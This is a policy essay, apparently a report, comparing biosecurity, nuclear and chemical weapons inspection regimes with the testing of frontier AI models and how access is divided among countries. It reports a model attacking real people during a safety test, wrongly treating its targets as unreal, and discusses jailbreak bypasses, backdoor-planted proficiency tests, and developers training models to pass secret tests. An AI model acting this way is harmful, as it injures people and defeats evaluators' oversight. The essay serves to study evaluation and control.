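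Controls on dangerous pathogens also delay research. *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, in The Scientist, includes researchers' accounts of waiting six to nine months for access to a laboratory and nine months for a sample. One of the seven organisations that the Federal Select Agent Program newly registered in 2024 had applied in 2019, though applicants can cause delays themselves. Some steps are faster, and the program reports that it took an average of 19 working days to issue a final inspection report in 2025.

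Publication counts also leave out research that was never started. Berger (2018) looked for such losses in her case studies, including abandoned projects and missed training. The number of registered facilities fell from more than 400 at the end of 2012 to 230 in 2024, and the number of approved people fell by about a third. The rules may have deterred some of them, and others may have stopped needing the agents.

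### What carries over to AI models

The Select Agent Program approves the organisation, the people and the dangerous work separately, and this is the best idea to borrow from it. An AI evaluator could have its security inspected and its staff vetted once, and each developer would then only have to decide about the particular test. Laboratories already share background checks, so a guest researcher doesn't need a new one at every institution. AI evaluators sometimes get three days with a model, so they don't have time for weeks of paperwork with each developer.

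A licence should also cover whoever holds a model, including its developer. An AI law that applied only when a company released or shared a model would have the same gap as the 1997 rules, because the government would not know about a dangerous model that a company had built and kept for its own use.

Approving each transfer makes sense for copies of a model's weights, which should be rare. It would be impractical for individual requests to a model, since an evaluator may send thousands in a week. One approval could instead cover many requests and specify the tester, the model version, the safeguards removed and the date when access ends. Fine-tuning that might make a model more dangerous could need separate approval, as restricted experiments with pathogens do.

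A developer that removes a model's dangerous knowledge and then publishes its weights could make the same mistake as Dugway. Safety then depends on whether the removal worked, so someone other than the developer should check it on the exact version that will be released.

AI models are easier to control than pathogens in some ways. A tester can work remotely without the model's weights, whereas a microbiologist usually needs the sample. A developer that logs every request is also more likely to catch an insider misusing their access than a laboratory is, because no one can watch everything a scientist does at the bench. This advantage holds only if the insider uses the normal interface and someone reads the logs.

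Theft of the weights is harder to deal with. Growing bacteria takes skill and equipment, but anyone with a file can make any number of perfect copies. The original stays in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and the developer has to notice the data leaving its network. It also has to keep track of backups and old snapshots, which someone could forget as easily as a box of vials.

Pathogens and AI models can both be rebuilt, but this happens much faster with AI. AISI estimates that open-weight models match closed ones at hacking after roughly four to seven months. A list that officials reviewed every two years would still restrict models long after anyone could download an equivalent, and an evaluator that waited nine months for approval would be testing an obsolete model. The smallpox virus, by contrast, is no less dangerous than it was in 1980, and fewer people are now immune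 to it.

The exchange of influenza samples for vaccines is harder to copy for AI. Indonesia could bargain because others needed its samples. Most countries want access to AI models they don't have, and it is less clear what they could withhold.

Ownership may be the biggest obstacle. Both smallpox collections belong to government institutions. Among the organisations in the Select Agent Program, 42% are federal, state or local government bodies and 17% are commercial. Most restricted AI models belong to private companies, which have trade secrets to protect and plan to sell access to the models a regulator would control. A university that lost its registration would have to stop one line of research, whereas an AI developer could lose its main product. The developer would therefore fight a restriction much harder, and officials would probably hesitate much longer before imposing one.

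## How nuclear and chemical inspectors work without spreading weapons knowledge

A nuclear inspector who examines a warhead closely may learn something about how to build one. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have therefore had to find ways to confirm specific facts, such as the presence of plutonium in a sealed container, while learning as little as possible about the weapon. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because the best way to prove that a model can write a working attack is to have it write one.

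### What nuclear inspectors may see

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them. In return they promise to work towards disarmament and not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to make or accept them, and the treaty offers these members access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

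Nuclear inspection mostly covers states without nuclear weapons. Each declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the records by counting, weighing and measuring the material. They are trying to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, about what a first bomb would need. The five nuclear powers don't have to account for their material to the IAEA in this way. They have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but not their weapons.

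The IAEA also needs an inspected state's consent for each inspector, and the state can withdraw that consent at any time. Iran did this in September 2023 to several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The IAEA can propose replacements and, if repeated refusals hamper inspections, complain to its board. The rule protects states against spies, but it also lets them exclude the inspectors most likely to catch them cheating.

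A government can also stop cooperating altogether. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported in June that the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Since February, its inspectors had visited only one Iranian nuclear site, the Bushehr power plant.

Until the 1990s the IAEA mainly checked what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that the agency's yearly visits had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. An IAEA account of the inspections says the declared areas of Iraq's main nuclear centre covered little more than a quarter of the site.

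The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to sign. Those that sign must declare much more, and inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site.

Broader access would expose more secrets, so the protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. The hosts may cover equipment with sheets, put papers away and switch off screens. They may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. But the IAEA must still be able to get credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. If a host won't uncover a piece of equipment, for example, it might let an inspector wipe the wall behind the equipment for traces of uranium.

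Governments don't like to settle in advance every measure they will use to protect sensitive information. The US government's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) mentions a side document that lists only some of the measures the United States planned to use.

### Inside an information barrier

Managed access works when the host can cover up what is secret and show the inspector something else, but not when the inspector has to measure the secret object itself. For example, the radiation from a plutonium weapon component could reveal its mass and composition, and perhaps something about its shape. In such cases, an information barrier between the instrument and the inspector compares the measurements with a standard both sides have agreed on and shows only whether the object passed.

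Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on one of these devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries were considering putting plutonium from their weapons under IAEA inspection so that neither could use it again. The instruments were much like those nuclear inspectors already used (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*), and the difficulty was hiding most of what they measured.

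JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency, and VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from a Vienna research centre, describe the tests. An inspection would have gone roughly like this:

1. The host and the inspectors agree on the tests and on the threshold for each. Both sides examine the equipment.
2. The inspectors try the device on unclassified samples, with all the data visible, to see that it gives the right answers. The operators then switch it to a secure mode.
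3. The host brings in a closed container. A gamma-ray detector looks for plutonium and compares the amounts of two forms of it, plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. Weapons-grade plutonium has little of the first.
4. A second instrument counts neutrons, from which the computer works out the mass of plutonium.
5. The device shows a green or red light for each test and erases the measurements.
6. The inspectors seal the container and keep it under watch, so nobody has to measure it again.

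The neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240, so the computer must use the gamma-ray result to find the total mass of plutonium. If the computer finds 240 grams of plutonium-240, and this makes up 6% of the plutonium, the object contains 240 ÷ 0.06 = 4,000 grams, or 4 kilograms. If the threshold is 2 kilograms, the light turns green. The inspectors learn that the object contains at least 2 kilograms but not that it contains 4.

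The threshold has to stay fixed. If inspectors could keep changing it, each answer would halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 8 grams.

Both sides also have to trust the machine. The host worries that it will leak secrets, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. A machine that always showed a green light would protect the host's secrets without verifying anything. The IAEA insisted on being able to draw independent conclusions, even though the treaty obliged the two nuclear powers to keep weapons designs from it. One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspectors pick one to use and another to take apart. They can't take home the one that measured the weapon component, because it may still hold secrets.

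The three tests would not have proved that a container held part of a warhead, since a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium of the right mass would also have passed. A related American system added a symmetry test, which an object failed if any of eight groups of detectors recorded a neutron count more than 15% from the average. Extra tests make cheating harder, but each one also reveals a little more about the object.

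The Trilateral Initiative produced a workable method and a draft agreement, but neither country submitted any weapons plutonium under it. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, pointed out that the parties had made no legal commitment. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who spent years as an IAEA inspector, attributes its end to the risk that inspectors from non-nuclear states would learn about weapons design (Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*). Others blame a change of political mood in Washington and Moscow. Engineering seems not to have been the main obstacle, because scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

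Britain and Norway then tested whether a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. Hoibraten (2011) calls the project the first collaboration of its kind between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state. To keep British secrets out of the exercise, the two countries swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain sent the inspectors.

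The teams negotiated the rules during a visit in December 2008. In June 2009 the British inspectors followed the dismantling of an imaginary warhead through a mock facility in Norway, with a radioactive cobalt source used in place of the plutonium. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that the exercise included the first field test of its information barrier, using two prototypes that the countries had designed together.

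The trial showed that a non-nuclear state could help design a device that both sides were willing to use. But Britain and Norway are allies, and there was no real bomb to hide. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists confidence in the verification process as a separate area of research, alongside managed access and the barriers. That seems right, since rival governments could have a working device and still not trust its results.

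### Who was allowed to read the weapons documents

Twice, inspectors came across documents about how to build a bomb. An information barrier couldn't help, because somebody had to read them.

In September 1991 the IAEA's team in Iraq raided two office buildings in Baghdad. Americans made up about 90% of the raiding party, according to Kelley, who later became the team's deputy leader. Iraqi officials took back the documents from the first building. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand over the documents they had found and spent several days surrounded in a car park. They got two progress reports on the weapons programme out of the country, and translators worked on them in Vienna.

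The weapons design experts on the Iraq teams came from the five nuclear powers, which nominated them at the request of the IAEA or the UN commission in charge of disarming Iraq, Physics Today reported in 1992. But Kelley's account doesn't suggest that only their nationals could read documents during the raids. The searchers needed Arabic, and some were ordinary IAEA staff. Access was stricter for the full declarations Iraq later wrote about its programme. Only the five governments received complete copies, because parts of the declarations would have helped someone build a weapon.

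The five didn't keep the secret very well. A US Army team publishing captured Iraqi documents put unredacted parts of one declaration, including information on bomb design, on a public website. The IAEA's Iraq office noticed and asked the United States to take them down. Kelley says it isn't clear how many people had read or copied them by then.

Libya's documents were more dangerous. When it gave up its secret weapons programme in December 2003, Libya revealed that it had a full set of nuclear weapon drawings from Pakistan. Western intelligence agencies had not known about them. Two IAEA inspectors, Kelley and a Frenchman, examined the drawings. Both were weapons engineers whose governments had cleared them to see such designs. They had one day before the documents went to the United States and Britain for safekeeping.

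In Libya, only nationals of nuclear-armed states examined the designs, and Kelley gives several reasons. The treaty forbids the five nuclear powers to help other countries make weapons, and he concludes that inspectors who need to see designs must come from those five states. The IAEA's staff come from more than a hundred countries without nuclear weapons and have no security clearances. The agency, which Kelley thought had a "primitive sense of security", also refused to store the drawings because it had no way to protect them.

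The restriction had drawbacks. The two inspectors could say publicly only that the drawings were consistent with a type of nuclear weapon, and that the IAEA couldn't judge whether it would work. With so few people involved, the agency also kept poor records. It lost its files on a similar investigation in South Africa and shredded some of them after they turned up in 2008. Kelley's account is first-hand, but hardly anyone else can check it.

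Still, one day with the drawings was enough for the two men to work out what equipment Libya would have needed to build the weapon, such as particular machine tools and explosives. They then visited about 20 sites to see whether Libya had it. Other inspectors could have used the same equipment list without seeing the design.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, so it has no privileged group like the five nuclear powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

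The convention sorts chemicals into three lists. The first, Schedule 1, covers chemicals that the United Nations says have "little or no peaceful purpose", including nerve agents such as sarin. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, and only for medicine, research or protection against chemical attack. It may send them only to another member, which may not pass them on, and both must tell the OPCW 30 days before any transfer.

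Chemical inspectors mostly visit factories and military sites that a country has declared. The UK government (2016) tells companies that the aim is essentially to check that the site's declaration is accurate. Managed access works much as it does for nuclear sites, but in the most intrusive inspections the host can also ask inspectors to test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals and their breakdown products. This lets a company show that it isn't making nerve gas while keeping the recipe for a new pesticide secret.

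The OPCW relies on its members' laboratories for samples that need fuller analysis. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in 24 countries, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States. A laboratory must have outside accreditation and must normally take a proficiency test every year, in which it must identify chemicals that the organisers have hidden in samples. To stay in good standing, it needs at least two As and a B in its last three tests.

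The tests are hard. In one, with eight hidden chemicals, seven regular participants found them all and got an A, five missed one and got a B, and six got a C (OPCW (2025)). In March 2026 four designated laboratories were suspended, which meant they couldn't receive real samples. The list doesn't mark which, but only four, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, have had a C or worse since 2023.

The OPCW doesn't reveal which laboratory worked on which case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*, and it can have two laboratories check each other. After the attack on Ghouta, Syria, in August 2013, the OPCW's own laboratory split the samples and sent them to two designated laboratories. Both found sarin, former OPCW director-general Uzumcu (2024) recalled in a speech.

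The convention's most powerful tool is the challenge inspection. Any member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in that country, declared or not. The accused country can manage the inspectors' access but can't refuse the inspection. No national of either country may be on the inspection team.

No member had ever requested a challenge inspection by June 2022, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022), and there seems to have been no request since. Uzumcu said that continuing reports of chemical attacks in Syria should normally have led to one, but no country was willing to ask. A government that accuses another risks retaliation, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

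The OPCW keeps training for a challenge inspection, but by mid-2022 only 33 of its members had given its aircraft permanent permission to fly in.

The IAEA's record is similar. Its agreements allow it to demand a special inspection, but Kelley counts only two attempts, both in the early 1990s: one in Romania, which had invited the inspectors itself, and one in North Korea, which turned them away. Kelley thinks the IAEA has in effect forfeited the right by not using it. The European Commission risks the same with its legal power to demand access to AI models, which it doesn't appear to have used yet. An early, routine evaluation of a cooperative developer would make a later demand to a hostile one look less like an accusation.

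### What AI testing could borrow

The OPCW's proficiency tests are the easiest inspection practice to copy for AI. Testing an evaluator once on a model with a planted fault, before granting it access, shows only that the team was good enough at the time. An accrediting body could instead send every evaluator a few models each year, some with a hidden backdoor or ability and some without. A team that guessed would have a 1 in 64 chance of being right about all of six models. The body could suspend evaluators that failed, as the OPCW does, without accusing anyone of bad faith. Yearly tests may be too rare for AI, though, because a method that finds backdoors in one model may not work on the next, whereas sarin is the same molecule every year.

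Sending the same material to two testers would also help, but both need to answer the same question. Both laboratories tested the Ghouta samples for sarin, whereas AISI and Irregular probably meant different things by "hardened" when they judged GPT-6 Astra.

A yes-or-no answer suits precise claims. For example, a government could ask whether a model answers more than an agreed share of secret questions about nerve agents. A secure enclave could serve as the information barrier and release only the yes or no. The limit on repeated questions would matter here too, because a developer that could keep submitting slightly different models and see whether each one passed could work out what the secret test measured and train the model to pass it.

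The rules on nationality are harder to apply to AI. The nuclear rule depends on a treaty that names the countries that may have the secret, and no such list exists for AI. But the Iraq teams also included German and Dutch experts on gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Both countries already had centrifuges, though neither has nuclear weapons. The practical rule seems to have been to show a secret to people who already knew most of it, and AI testers could do the same. For instance, a model's answers about warhead design should go to government weapons scientists.

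The convention's rule for challenge inspections, which keeps out both the accuser and the accused, would also be useful for AI testing. If one AI company claimed that a rival's model was dangerous, nobody with a stake in either company should test it.

Checking nationality is a poor substitute for vetting, however. Kelley describes a meeting at which Hussein Kamel, a senior Iraqi defector, recognised the UN's interpreter as someone who worked for him. Other inspectors showed the Iraqis secret aerial photographs to speed things up. The UN commission also let some missile inspectors plant listening or sensing devices unrelated to their mission, which Kelley says damaged the commission's reputation beyond repair. A security agency could damage the reputation of AI testing in the same way if it used its access to a restricted model to prepare its own operations.

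In Iraq in 2003, a French-led team made two exact copies of each computer drive it searched and took a digital fingerprint of the data. The inspectors kept one copy and left the other with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal. A developer and an evaluator would do well to handle test transcripts the same way, so that neither could later accuse the other of tampering.

### Checking a declaration and searching for the unknown

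The comparison with AI evaluation is weakest when inspectors are checking a specific claim. When a state declares 40 kilograms of plutonium, the inspector knows what to measure and what result would confirm the declaration. Someone evaluating a new AI model often doesn't know what to look for, because the developer may not know what the model can do either.

Inspectors have repeatedly missed things because they looked only for what was on their lists. A company in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya without the IAEA noticing, because the agency was watching nuclear material and the parts were ordinary metal. In Libya's missile factories, Kelley and his colleague found furnaces that could have been adapted to melt uranium for a bomb. The IAEA soon stopped inspecting the factories because they didn't handle nuclear material.

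Chemical inspectors had the same weakness with Novichok, the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The convention bans any poison intended as a weapon, but Novichok agents weren't on its lists until June 2020. Before then, a test limited to listed chemicals could have missed Novichok. Britain had invited the OPCW to Salisbury, so scientists could analyse the samples fully and identify the poison.

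A pass-or-fail result can mislead even when the test covers the right subject. An information barrier would have shown a green light for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's biological threat questions, because its score was below the warning line. Only someone who could read the answers would have seen that the model refused many of the questions, which made the score unreliable.

Cheating would also be much easier for an AI developer than for a host under the Trilateral Initiative, because they would have different aims. A dishonest host would have tried to make ordinary material pass for a weapon, which requires the right plutonium in the right amount. A dishonest developer would want a dangerous model to pass for a harmless one, and would only need to make it fail a test.

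It would therefore make more sense to use the two kinds of inspection in sequence. A few vetted people would first explore a new model with deep access, much as the two engineers read the Libyan drawings. They would turn their findings into specific tests, which many more evaluators could run while seeing only the results. The engineers could rely on their list because bomb designs change slowly, but the vetted group would have to explore again with each major model.

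Open-ended searches are hard to finish because nobody can prove there is nothing left to find. In Iraq, informants claimed there was enriched uranium buried in graveyards and weapons factories hidden under Saddam Hussein's palaces. The graveyard story made no technical sense, and inspectors found nothing at the palaces. But Kelley says the United States was still pressing inspectors in 2003 to say that there were "unsettled issues", most of them minor and unlikely ever to be settled. An AI evaluator and a developer should agree before a search starts on how long it will last and what would justify extending it. Otherwise the developer could call any search excessive, and an evaluator that wanted to keep its access could always find one more thing to check.

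## Dividing access among countries

American companies make nearly all of the restricted models discussed so far, so whether another country can test one depends largely on the US government, which changed its position repeatedly in 2026. In June it barred foreigners from using two models, but it relented within three weeks. In September it asked developers to delay access for British testers, then dropped the request in October.

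### Eighteen days of export controls

At the end of May, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic told the European Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). No EU agency had used Mythos before. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was releasing Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government".

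Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used either model. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It shut out AISI and ENISA, and would have applied to a Canadian working for an evaluator in California. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

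According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department reportedly acted because an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The bypass would let people use the model to find unknown flaws and write exploits. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

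Restricting access by nationality was a poor response to a jailbreak, since American criminals could use it as easily as foreign ones. The order also shut out AISI, which had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and could have helped test a fix. But Commerce had acted under export law, which deals with foreigners.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5, and the government kept restricting it for another four days.

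The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly because Anthropic was still working with the government on which foreign partners could have access. The government therefore continued to influence access after the legal ban ended, 18 days after it began.

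### What the letter relied on

Export-control law lets Commerce require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information go abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce normally publishes its rules, but it can tell a company by private letter that particular exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never before used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

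The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that what Mythos can reportedly do provides some factual basis for using the second power, but it found no precedent for using that power to require licences for people in every other country as well.

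It was also unclear whether Commerce could control the models. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights. The June letter covered the models themselves and treated remote use as an export. But in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the customer received no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power.

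This question matters a lot to evaluators because most of them work remotely. If the letter was lawful, the government can require a developer to get a licence for every foreign tester who needs a login, but it may only be able to ask if the older opinions were right. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but the controls ended before a court ruled.

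Mayer Brown suggests that, instead of sending one-off letters, Commerce could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Foreign institutes would then at least know in advance which models needed a licence. Just Security doubts that Commerce has much alternative to the letters unless the government will consider broader AI safety rules.

### Britain's place in the queue

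Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first major model AISI had not received before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three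 models that the companies had launched two days earlier: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

A senior official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier. Both could be true if US agencies had already finished with Astra.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he warned, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Telegraph wrote that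 Narayan had lobbied for the change, so Britain regained its access through persuasion and could lose it again without any change in the law.

### What AISI and ENISA have received

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Was testing it in July | Access confirmed on 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested it before release | Had access by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access before release | No access when it received Mythos 5 |
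| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | Tested it | No public confirmation found |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Tested it with cyber safeguards off | No public confirmation found |

AISI appears to have recovered its position. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a section on AISI's tests, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AISI also had access to both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled for the results it published on 1 December.

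ENISA got access much later. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 93 days after the launch, and the export controls account for only 18 of those days. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by then. Selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

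But ENISA already had a powerful model to study, GPT-6 Astra. It also isn't the EU's AI regulator. That is the AI Office, which seems not to have used its legal power to demand access. European organisations can apply for Mythos through the verification programmes described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but these are for cybersecurity and biomedical work and don't guarantee the kind of access a safety evaluator needs.

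### The American case for going first

The White House's stated aim in September was to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A new model can find serious flaws that nobody has repaired.
2. Until someone repairs them, each additional organisation with the model makes an attack more likely.
3. The government can secure American systems faster if it gets the model before anyone else.
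4. Allies lose little by waiting, because they will get the model soon afterwards.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, since Glasswing's partners and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. The second is true in general but a weak reason to exclude AISI. In June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and adding AISI would have increased that number by less than 1%. The known breach of Mythos Preview came through an Anthropic contractor, not an allied government.

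An American official could reply that a government differs from a bank because its spies might use the model to look for ways into American systems, and US courts could do little about it. AISI, for example, works with the NCSC, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. The concern is real, but the United States already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with Britain. The concern is stronger for ENISA, which serves 27 countries that the United States does not trust equally.

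As for the third premise, the American government needs early access to the model but not exclusive access. AISI and American testers can work at the same time, though the developer then has to support two teams. Much of the same software runs in both countries, so if British testers find a flaw in Windows, the repair protects American hospitals too. It makes more sense for the United States to go first when the flaws are in software that only it uses, such as some military systems.

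Whether the fourth premise holds depends on when the developer releases the model. If it does so as soon as the American tests finish, allied testers get the model at the same time as customers, too late to influence the release. If it waits for them, a two-week British test after the 30-day American access period would bring the total delay to 44 days, almost a quarter of a six-month lead over open-weight models. The two governments could finish in 30 days if they tested at the same time.

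The official quoted by Politico also gave a simpler reason, that "they're American companies", which is about who owns the technology and has little to do with security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects more arguments of this kind. In The Next Web's account of his argument, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network of institutes with early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. But AISI can't delay a launch or fine a developer, so its only power over an American company is to tell people what it found.

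### The case for letting allies in

The British think tank Chatham House argues in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that denying foreign safety institutes access does not prepare the United States for a global crisis caused by AI, such as a financial crash. It says that denying access weakens both the evidence and the trusted cooperation that governments would need. The argument depends on the assumptions that AI's dangers cross borders, that additional institutes notice things others miss, and that they need access to do so. If these are right, denying access also harms the country that does it.

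The first premise is hard to dispute, at least for cyberattacks and pandemics. The second has some support from AISI's record. Its Zero Energy network gave outsiders their clearest evidence of what the Astra models could do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why Mythos 5 had attacked real people during AISI's test in July. In simulated versions of that test, the model often decided without good reason that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would hurt real people.

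Anthropic had already reached a similar conclusion in September, but AISI also found similar results in models from other developers, which a company that studies only its own models would have missed.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. He called AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". Not every allied institute would necessarily add as much. ENISA doesn't appear to have published findings from its tests of Mythos 5, so there is little to judge it by.

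The obvious American answer is to expand CAISI, because it is a problem for a country to depend on a foreign institute to test its own companies' models. Each extra test site also adds risk, as AISI's July incident showed. But CAISI can't hire and train a staff equivalent to AISI's before the next few models come out. AISI also noticed its incident within three days, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident.

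The third premise is weaker than it looks, because an institute without early access could still test commercially available models, study open-weight models and write test questions for others to run. But it couldn't test a version without safeguards before release, and its staff would gradually know less about what the newest models can do.

Chatham House also argues, correctly, that restrictions won't fully stop powerful technology from spreading, but even a few months' delay helps defenders. A stronger objection to the June controls is that they kept defenders in allied countries from using that time.

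Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber official, argued in June in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the restrictions were undermining American cybersecurity, and that the administration needed a strategy to keep allies' support and preserve trust in American AI. Countries that can't count on American models can turn to Chinese developers, who publish models that anyone can download.

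### How many testers are enough?

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each testing body independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw in a model and a 2% chance of leaking something harmful. With *n* bodies, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of bodies | Chance of finding the flaw | Added by the last body | Chance of a leak | Added by the last body |
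|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0 points | 2.0% | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 51.0% | 21.0 | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 65.7% | 14.7 | 5.9% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 10.3 | 7.8% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 88.2% | 5.0 | 11.4% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 96.0% | 1.7 | 16.6% | 1.7 |

Adding a third body raises detection by 14.7 points and leak risk by 1.9 points. Adding a ninth raises each by about 1.7 points. If a leak and a missed flaw did equal harm, the ninth would bring almost no net benefit, and a tenth would do more harm than good.

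In practice, institutes share methods, learn from each other's published work and sometimes swap staff. Suppose their shared methods can detect only half of all dangerous flaws, and each body has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw in that half. Each still finds 30% of flaws overall, but the third body now adds only 4.8 points instead of 14.7. The fourth adds 1.9 points, about the same as the added leak risk. However many such bodies were added, they would still miss the other half of the flaws. A team with unusual methods is therefore more useful than another team like the existing ones, even if it is somewhat less skilled.

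Remote access has the opposite effect. Suppose that keeping the weights with the developer and limiting each login cuts the chance of a leak to 0.5% per body. The chance of a leak from at least one of nine bodies would then be 4.4% instead of 16.6%, and adding bodies would be worthwhile up to the twelfth. Some of this benefit would disappear if the same limits made tests less effective.

The number of bodies worth giving access also depends heavily on how harmful a leak would be compared with a missed flaw. If a leak is five times as harmful, the number is four, and if it is ten times as harmful, the number is two. If a missed flaw is five times as harmful as a leak, the number rises to thirteen. A large group might be justified if the leak would be an exploit for a browser that updates itself within days, but perhaps only two bodies if it would be instructions for making a pathogen.

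The two harms can also fall on different countries. The United States may lose its lead if a model leaks, while a missed flaw threatens everyone who uses the affected software. The American and British governments could therefore agree on how likely each harm is and still want different numbers of testers.

### Seven ways to divide access

The table rates seven possible rules on how well they would detect danger, how likely they are to cause leaks, and how fast and fair they would be.

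| Rule | Detection | Leak risk | Speed | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
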